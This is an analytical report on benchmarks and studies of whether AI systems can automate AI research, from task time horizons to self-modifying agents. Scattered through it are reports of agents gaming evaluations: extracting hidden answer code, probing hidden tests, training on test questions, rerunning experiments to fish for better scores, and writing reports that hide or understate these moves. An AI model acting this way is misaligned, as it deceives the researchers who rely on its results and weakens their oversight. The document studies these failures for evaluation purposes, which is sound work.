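The growth models assume an AI system that can do research. To find out how close today's systems are, researchers often use tasks in which people set the goal and the scoring, and the AI has to find the method. A typical example is making a piece of training code run faster. A program can score these tasks, so testers can run them many times and compare models. But even a perfect score would not show that a model could have chosen a worthwhile goal itself.

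### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known of these measures is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of them as quickly as they can. A model attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

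A model's horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time the model can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A model also does not reliably complete every task shorter than its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

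Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Anthropic puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours a year after that. Then METR began to run out of hard tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and in May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". In June METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR could not put an upper limit on its ability. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that view partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

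The newest results come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had by then added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. Faisal's news article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, a figure it takes from The Information, and that the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. When nobody has timed a person on a long task, the accuracy of the horizon depends on the estimate of how long a person would take.

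Even for shorter tasks, the exact figures are less reliable than the trend. METR averages the times of successful human attempts only. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that including failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than a tenth in every version of the analysis. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

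Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a half-hour task is barely harder for AI than a two-minute one, but that difficulty climbs steadily beyond half an hour. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

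Cheating may be the worst problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. The model's time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats such runs, so a single estimate would mean little.

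### What a one per cent gain costs

The time horizon is based only on whether a model passes or fails each task, and it doesn't specify how much the model may spend. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that addresses both problems, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The budget covers wages, the cost of running the AI, and the computing power for experiments.

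METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR noted that by April 2026 AI agents were credited with four of the recent records. The model is tiny by commercial standards, but ideas from the contest do spread. Muon, a training method first invented for NanoGPT, is now widely used.

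To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. Their answers implied about 16 hours of labour for each 1 per cent gain, most of it on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then started its agents from the 78th record, set in March 2026, with a budget of up to about $10,000 per run.

The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR re-tested the final versions of their work. GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5 per cent. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At METR's rate, people could have produced Opus 4.8's gain for around $3,750. The Decoder puts the total human effort on the contest at about $250,000.

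Running an agent ten times would not produce ten times the gain, even if it beats a person on a budget of $1,000, according to a model from METR that compares optimising to picking apples. In the model, an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. It finds those cheaply, and then further spending brings in very little, while a person goes on finding others at a steadier rate. Once agents no longer have this limitation, they will have no expenditure horizon, the level of spending at which their returns fall behind a human's. If that happened across all the work of building frontier models, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

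The price of human work is a very rough estimate, although an AI model that judged the effort behind each contribution arrived at a similar figure. METR argues that an error in this estimate probably wouldn't change the models' ranking. The agents were also wasteful, with experiments making up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR expects that a better setup would make each gain cheaper, but probably wouldn't raise the largest gain an agent could reach. A bigger limitation is that the trial is dated, since its newest Claude model was Opus 4.8 and several stronger models have come out since then.

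### From threefold to 52-fold

Anthropic runs a test with a very similar goal and gets very different results. With each new release, staff give the new model code that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

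Anthropic describes Claude as superhuman at this part of research, but warns in a footnote that the result "should not be read as a real-world training speedup". The size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The code in Anthropic's test must leave plenty if one person can quadruple its speed within a working day. Contributors had been refining the speedrun code for almost two years before METR's agents started on it, and the best agent gained 1.5 per cent. The code that companies use to train their largest models is probably closer to the speedrun code, because even a small saving at that scale is worth a lot of money.

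Anthropic recommends looking at how the models compare with each other and with a person. The rise from 3 to 52 on an unchanged test is strong evidence that Claude got much better at this sort of work within a year. The human comparison is less informative because it stops at eight hours, and Anthropic gives no figure for what a person or a team would achieve in a month.

A 52-fold gain in a script's speed also doesn't make a researcher 52 times more productive. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that comes closer to measuring productivity. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight working hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.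 The pilot covered one task, and because everyone had an AI to help them, it measured the advantage of a newer model over an older one. The advantage over having no AI could be much larger.

### Making a better model

PostTrainBench, a benchmark published in March 2026, tests whether agents can improve a model, not just train it faster. Each agent gets a small pretrained model, one H100 chip, ten hours, and a target such as a set of mathematics problems. The agent must find or generate the training data, pick a method and carry out the post-training, with no suggested strategy.

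In the published results, the models that the best agent trained scored 23.2 per cent on average, compared with 51.1 per cent for the versions that the models' own developers post-trained. The agents did better on some narrow targets. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small models to score 89 per cent on a test of calling software tools, while Google's own version scored 67 per cent.

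The comparison with humans is unfair in both directions. The companies had far more than ten hours and a single chip, but they were trying to make a good general assistant, while each agent could optimize for a single benchmark. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading a model that someone else had already post-trained and submitting it as their own. The agents in the published results are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what today's models could do.

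### OpenAI's index and its debugging tasks

OpenAI's index of self-improvement ability combines several kinds of research work, including finding faults in research systems, speeding up the low-level programs that run on AI chips, improving training recipes, running experiments and helping to improve another model. According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent on the index in July 2026 and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7.

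That is a good list, but OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, how much each counts, or the formula that combines them, so the score can't be read as a pass rate or as a measure of how close AI is to building its successor. A rise of 16 points might reflect a broad improvement or a large jump on one heavily weighted task. Outsiders also can't give the same test to human researchers, so they can't tell whether an expert would score above or below 57.9 per cent.

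Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Like the speed tests, these tasks have a fixed goal, which is to find what caused a problem. But there may be no score to show the model whether it is making progress. An agent trying to make code faster can measure the speed after each attempt, but one looking for a fault can try twenty plausible explanations and learn only that all of them are wrong. Chan and colleagues don't give a failure rate, so the example shows that people can still do some of this work better, but not how much of it.

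### Why a pass can fail to carry over

SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, gives a model a real bug report and checks its fix by running the project's own tests. Models' scores rose from the low single digits to nearly perfect in about two years. For a study published in March 2026, METR asked maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes to accept, to review fixes that AI agents had written for a version of this benchmark. The maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the fixes that had passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they turned down human-written fixes. Some of the rejected fixes broke other code or didn't properly solve the problem, and others were too poorly written to keep.

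The study covered agents from 2024 and 2025, and today's would probably do better. Unlike human programmers, the agents also had no chance to revise their work after criticism. But better models don't fix the basic problem, which is that a project's tests check only what somebody thought to test. In the speedrun trial, the contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, and described most of them as adjustments to existing settings. Some of the agents' tricks, such as switching off parts of the training just before the finish, improved the score but would have been useless in practice.

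Missing context is another reason. METR's tasks include everything a newcomer needs to know, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced researcher relies on years of knowledge about a particular system, much of it unwritten. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

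Training probably widens the gap. Newsroom America notes that much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from practice on problems with checkable answers. Fixed-goal tests use the same sort of problem, so models are likely to look better on them than on work in general. A developer might even have trained its models on the test itself, which METR could not rule out for the speedrun. Cunningham and colleagues raise a related possibility that matters more for an intelligence explosion. AI might become extremely good at some kinds of algorithmic improvement but not others, and the kinds it is worse at would then limit the whole loop.

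Some early figures suggest that models do worse on AI companies' own work than METR's time horizons imply. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of the company's own research tasks that take two to four hours. If METR's curve applied to these tasks, a model with a time horizon of a working week should do far better. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. The lengths extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times those that OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times those that Google found. These multiples are rough, because Naam inferred the METR-based lengths from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from direct tests. Even if the multiples were several times too large, a time horizon would still be a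 poor guide to what a model can do inside an AI company.

### Small experiments and full-sized models

These tests give better evidence about running small experiments than about any other part of designing a successor. When the goal is clear and feedback is quick, AI can already do in hours what would take a skilled person much longer, at least until the easier improvements run out. The tests give much weaker evidence that agents can decide what data a model needs, and none about whether they can choose a research direction, because people chose it before each test began.

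The small scale of these tests limits what they show about training. A speedrun takes less than two minutes on eight chips, while a frontier training run can take months. METR points out that developers may not know whether a new pretraining method works on a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on computing power. An agent that succeeds by making a change, timing it and trying again can't do that hundreds of times at full size. It would have to judge from small runs which changes will still help in a very large one, and these tests don't measure how well it can do so. Improvements to post-training and to how efficiently finished models run are often much cheaper to check, so if agents take over parts of the training work completely, they will probably start there.

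## Tests of AI on open-ended research and judgement

In the tests so far, people chose the goal and a program usually scored the results. Researchers also have to come up with ideas, decide which experiments would settle a question, and notice when a result is wrong. Much of this depends on research judgement (often called research taste), which means choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to drop an approach. Anthropic thinks people still have an advantage over AI in this area. Judgement is hard to score with a program, so testers have compared agents' ideas with published discoveries, asked experts to grade agents' papers, and reviewed real research sessions to see whether an AI would have made a better decision.

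### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, built InnovationEval to test whether agents can invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they have never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results.

The paper's technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), is a form of post-training. A model practising on problems with checkable answers usually learns from a single number per attempt, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If a 200-line program fails, the 0 doesn't show which line was at fault. But the checker often produces an error message too, and SDPO uses it. The same model processes its failed attempt with the error message added to its input, and predicts each fragment of the attempt again. Where these better-informed predictions differ from the original ones,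 training moves the model towards the new predictions. Because the model acts as its own teacher, it doesn't need a stronger model to learn from.

Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to beat a strong existing method, giving each model 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour on one AI chip) and no internet access. Each had to think of an idea, implement it, run the experiments, interpret the results, and decide when to stop.

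On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. The method also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the improvements that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

The agents' own reports gave a better impression of their work. Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs, which lets chance raise the best score. If repeated runs of one method differ by about a point from their average, the best of ten will typically beat the average by a point and a half, although the method hasn't changed. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints"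 (saved copies of the model). Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both reports also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or drew on existing work. Epoch can't tell how much of this was deliberate. Either way, somebody would have to check every result, which uses up the time that automation was meant to save.

Lack of ideas was only part of the problem, since even a model that knows a method can fail to make it work. By the time Epoch finished its analysis, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't mention this in its report. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate trial, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts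 matched the original result.

The test covers only one technique and sets a hard standard. Epoch chose SDPO knowing that it had worked, while many other ideas in the field failed in the same period, so a typical human team with the same budget might not have matched it either. Still, this kind of test is close to what designing a successor requires, and Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research. They add that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

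### Closing 97 per cent of a gap

Six months earlier, Anthropic had reported a much better result from agents working on an open problem in AI safety. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to supervise systems that they can't fully check. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. They score a method by the share it closes of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers.

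Anthropic's agents closed 97 per cent of the gap, compared with about 23 per cent for two human researchers working for roughly a week. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, the agents would have reached 79.4 and the researchers about 64.6. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people work in a week, and used roughly $18,000 of compute.

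The 97 and the 15 measure different things, because Epoch compared its agents with a successful published method, while Anthropic compared its agents with what two people could do in a week. Epoch's agents also started from a strong method, so the easier improvements had probably already been made. In Anthropic's study, the human researchers had left more than three-quarters of the gap open, so the agents had plenty of room to improve on their work, as they did with the unrefined starting code in Anthropic's speed-up test.

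The rules also mattered. Epoch wanted a new technique, so it gave little credit for borrowed ones and subtracted gains from lucky reruns and slower training. In Anthropic's study, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so the agents could concentrate on raising the score, a task well suited to parallel agents that share results. Neither study separates the effects of these differences, and the agents may also have differed in ability. But together the results fit the pattern of the fixed-goal tests, in which agents do very well as long as they have a clear score and room to improve it.

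Anthropic also says that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This is a serious limitation for building successors, because a method that works only in the small setting where agents found it doesn't help build the next frontier model. A person or a better agent would still have to find out why it failed.

### Fixing known faults

A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested more thoroughly whether agents' discoveries carry over. The agents had to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Correcting such behaviour is part of alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend.

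For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent an explanation afterwards. A monitoring model then checked the code. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents could all see the scores and build on one another's code.

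Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven progress. For instance, a method that closed 81 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on one benchmark and 1 per cent on another would have an arithmetic mean of 41 per cent but a geometric mean of 9 per cent. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, and hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents.

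The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. Gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The monitoring found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted the same method, trying to get a higher score by chance, as in InnovationEval, and others had secretly used benchmark data.

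For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. On three of them, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

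But the people got one attempt each and no results to learn from, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150. Picking the top score from so many noisy measurements overstates how good the method is. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as support for a division of labour, rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what they find. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher, so the search doesn't have to be efficient to be worthwhile.

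The study also tested whether agents benefit from human direction. The agents started from a researcher's idea in 30 further runs and chose their own starting point in another 30. Starting from a researcher's idea did not improve the results. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need experienced researchers to guide them, which is fair for this task. But the agents in both groups had read the same literature, and people had already decided which behaviour they should fix and how to measure it, which takes more judgement than picking a first method to try.

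Another experiment came much closer to building a commercial model. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 post-train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model came close to the released model's scores on the ten faults. This shows that an AI can do useful post-training on a large model, at least for behaviour that people already know how to measure. The experiment measured only those ten faults, so its result doesn't apply to alignment as a whole.

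Many important questions in alignment have no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that leaving these questions to agents is dangerous, because the research can contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce convincing work that is wrong, and a company could go ahead with a new model in the false belief that it was safe. Chen and colleagues limited their study to faults with benchmarks partly to avoid this danger.

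### From a question to a paper

Much AI research starts with a question that has no agreed way to score the answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer each question without seeing the paper. It had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional computing credit and full internet access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

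The agents completed all the engineering without human help and proposed directions close to the ones the authors had taken. But they tested those ideas on small datasets they had hand-picked or generated, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both papers received clear rejection scores, 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

The agents also managed the projects badly. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They left more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent, although they could monitor their spending and had instructions encouraging them to use what remained. They also ignored strict limits on the paper's length.

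The agents' most revealing failure was how they handled criticism. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to send drafts to AI reviewers, and over dozens of rounds no review recommended acceptance. The reviewers identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. When the data can't support the conclusion, an agent may have to redesign the study and throw away several days of work, and these agents didn't do that.

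The study covered only two papers, too few to give a reliable failure rate. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the original software probably didn't cause them. Both models are now several releases old, and the results may not hold for the newest ones.

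Other AI-written papers have done better with reviewers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, published in Nature in March 2026, describes the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Three of its manuscripts went to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, another major conference. The reviewers did not know who had written each paper. One manuscript scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Chan and colleagues cite this as an early proof of concept.

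Passing this review shows that an automated system can produce a complete paper that specialists find acceptable for a workshop, but it is weak evidence that the research was good. Kirgis and colleagues point out that conference reviewers often lack expertise in a paper's exact subject and don't check every detail. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Because AI-written papers are cheap to produce, a developer could also submit many and announce only the successes. The AI Scientist's developers disclosed all three submissions, but three are too few to show how often the system succeeds.

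Its developers also built an automated reviewer, which scores papers using the NeurIPS guidelines. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that the reviewer's feedback is in line with average expert opinion, though the comparison involves papers from different conferences. Human committees often disagree, so agreeing with them about as well as they agree with each other is a modest standard. Such a reviewer could help sort drafts, but an AI laboratory couldn't rely on it to decide which findings are true.

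In most of these projects, people supplied at least the research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that chooses its own question within an area that people set in one or two sentences. The system produced five complete papers without further human input on the research. AI reviewers, which nobody had calibrated against human decisions, rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. In development runs, changing the description of the area changed the kind of research the system did, so people still had considerable influence over what it studied.

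### Doing the work of a research group

In October 2026, Epoch also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

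That doesn't mean AI can do 65 per cent of the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing. It then treated these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An agent running a laboratory could waste a lot of computing power following up a result like that.

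Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general capability index. Two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for any plan to have AI judge AI research.

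Epoch studies AI but doesn't build frontier models, so its tasks are only a partial guide to work inside an AI company. They show that a model can score highly and still leave a job unfinished, and that this can change. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

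### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as working out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

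Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the person could have done better, so it doesn't present this as an even contest. It reports in a footnote that at another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

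The second set provides a check on the judge, because a Claude that simply favoured other Claudes would have preferred their suggestions in both sets. It also changes what the 64 per cent means. If a model with these two success rates made every decision, it would improve on the researcher's choice more than half the time only if researchers were going wrong at more than about two-thirds of such moments. Chan and colleagues list the next-step result among cases where AI sometimes beats human experts. That is true of the first set, but in a real session nobody knows in advance whether the researcher is about to go wrong.

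The test is also limited because the judge knew where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse detour. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent on the same moments is stronger evidence, and suggests that newer models are getting better at proposing alternatives when a project is going badly. Such a model could give a researcher a useful second opinion without running the project.

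Anthropic has two replies to the objection that the judgement still left to humans matters most. One is that AI rarely advances through great new ideas. Most progress, it says, comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. The study of alignment faults supports this view, since agents made real progress by trying many methods against a good set of benchmarks. The shadow evaluations count against it, because the agents had the time and money to keep trying and still didn't reach an answer.

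Anthropic's other reply is that research taste may be like explaining why a joke is funny, which AI systems once couldn't do and then learned. The next-step results weakly support this. But Anthropic also concedes that more compute and data might never produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. It suggests that further progress would then require a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer.

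## Experiments with systems that modify themselves

In these experiments, an AI system works on part of itself or on the process that produces it, rather than on somebody else's model, code or question as in the tests described so far. The improved version may then make the next improvement. These experiments come closest to the loop that Good described, although none covers the whole job of designing and training a frontier model.

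### What a system can change

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program around it, which researchers call a harness. The harness holds the model's instructions and notes, gives it tools, and decides when to run it again. An agent can change all of this without altering the model. Its prompts and memory are the easiest to change. After failing to fix a bug, for example, it can leave a note to run the tests earlier next time. It can also rewrite the harness, perhaps to make five attempts at every problem and pick the best.

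A system can also generate or select the data for training its next version. It can change the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, through further training or by setting them directly. And it can improve the chips and low-level software that models run on, which makes later models cheaper to train.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves. The largest group, 393 papers, covers systems that improve while in use, mostly through better answers, prompts, memory or harnesses. Another 340 cover training on self-generated data or rewards, 318 cover better ways of judging results, and 139 cover automated research. Only 60 deal with theory, limits and safety. In nearly all this work, systems keep or discard changes based on an automatic score, while people audit the results and control deployment.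 The counts partly reflect the search terms, and AI companies may not publish their most advanced work.

Most of these systems repeat the same few steps. A model proposes a change, a program runs and scores the changed version, and the system keeps it if the score is good enough. The model then proposes another change, usually after seeing the earlier attempts and their scores. The system can improve even if most proposals are useless, as long as the scoring reliably picks out the good ones.

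### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly edits and tests programs, to speed up the training of its own Gemini models (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores the result. Two Gemini models propose edits after seeing earlier programs and their scores. The system runs each new program and stores the promising ones for use in later prompts.

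One target was a kernel, a low-level program, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel has to split large matrices into tiles that suit the chip, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve used half of a collection of real matrix shapes to search for a rule for choosing the size, and the researchers tested the rule on the other half. The rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the engineers' rule did, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Another AlphaEvolve rule, which assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity.

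Because these gains came in production systems, they are better evidence than a benchmark score, but they are small. One per cent of a three-month training run is about a day. A faster kernel also makes the next Gemini cheaper to train without making it better at inventing kernels. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say the feedback takes months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

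The work has since become routine. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The system also took two days to find better rules for managing cache memory, a task that had previously taken people months. Meta has a similar system, and *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speed-ups of 1.5 to 2 times on some of Meta's production workloads.

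### Telling recursion from repetition

An optimiser's score will rise even if the optimiser never changes, as long as it keeps its best result so far, so a rising score doesn't show that a system is getting better at improving itself. Researchers can test for that by giving the improved system and its predecessor the same target to improve and the same budget, and checking whether the improved system gains more.

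Take an invented example. Agent A scores 40 on a set of research tasks. It gets 50 attempts at rewriting its own code and produces agent B, which scores 50. B then gets 50 attempts at rewriting its own code and reaches 55. B gained less than A, but it started from better code, with fewer easy improvements left to find. For a fair comparison, A also has to work on B's code:

| Improver | Starting code | Score before | Score after 50 attempts |
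|---|---|---|---|
| A | A's | 40 | 50 |
| B | B's | 50 | 55 |
| A | B's | 50 | 53 |

Starting from the same code, B gains 5 points and A gains 3, so B is the better improver. If A had also reached 55, the result would not suggest that the loop had produced a better improver, because A, the original agent, could have done just as well by continuing.

Even a clear win for B wouldn't mean that progress was speeding up. In the example, the gain per round falls from 10 points to 5 because the difficulty of finding further improvements grows faster than the agent's ability to find them. A swapped-improver test can therefore show that a loop is recursive without showing that it will lead to an explosion.

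### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are almost never practical, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with one simple coding agent. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, and that agent studies its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the modified agent and archives it if it can still edit code. The archive keeps low-scoring agents too, because a change that lowers the score can make later improvements possible.

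After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had begun making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The changes also helped with another model. When the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5.

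Today's models score nearly perfectly on SWE-bench, so these results are no longer impressive, but the comparison with a fixed improver is still valuable. Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, even as the agents it modified got better. Its early gains soon tapered off, while the version in which improved agents modified themselves reached higher scores on both benchmarks.

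This is the best evidence from these experiments that an improved agent can be a better improver. It is not quite a swapped-improver test, because the two versions soon had different agents to work on, and a lucky early change could explain part of the gap. The experiment is also hard to repeat, since one run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks. The task suited the loop unusually well, because modifying an agent's code is a coding job and a coding benchmark measures something close to that skill. The language model inside these agents never changed, and getting better at editing a harness might not help an agent much with designing a new model.

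### AIDE² and the ignition test

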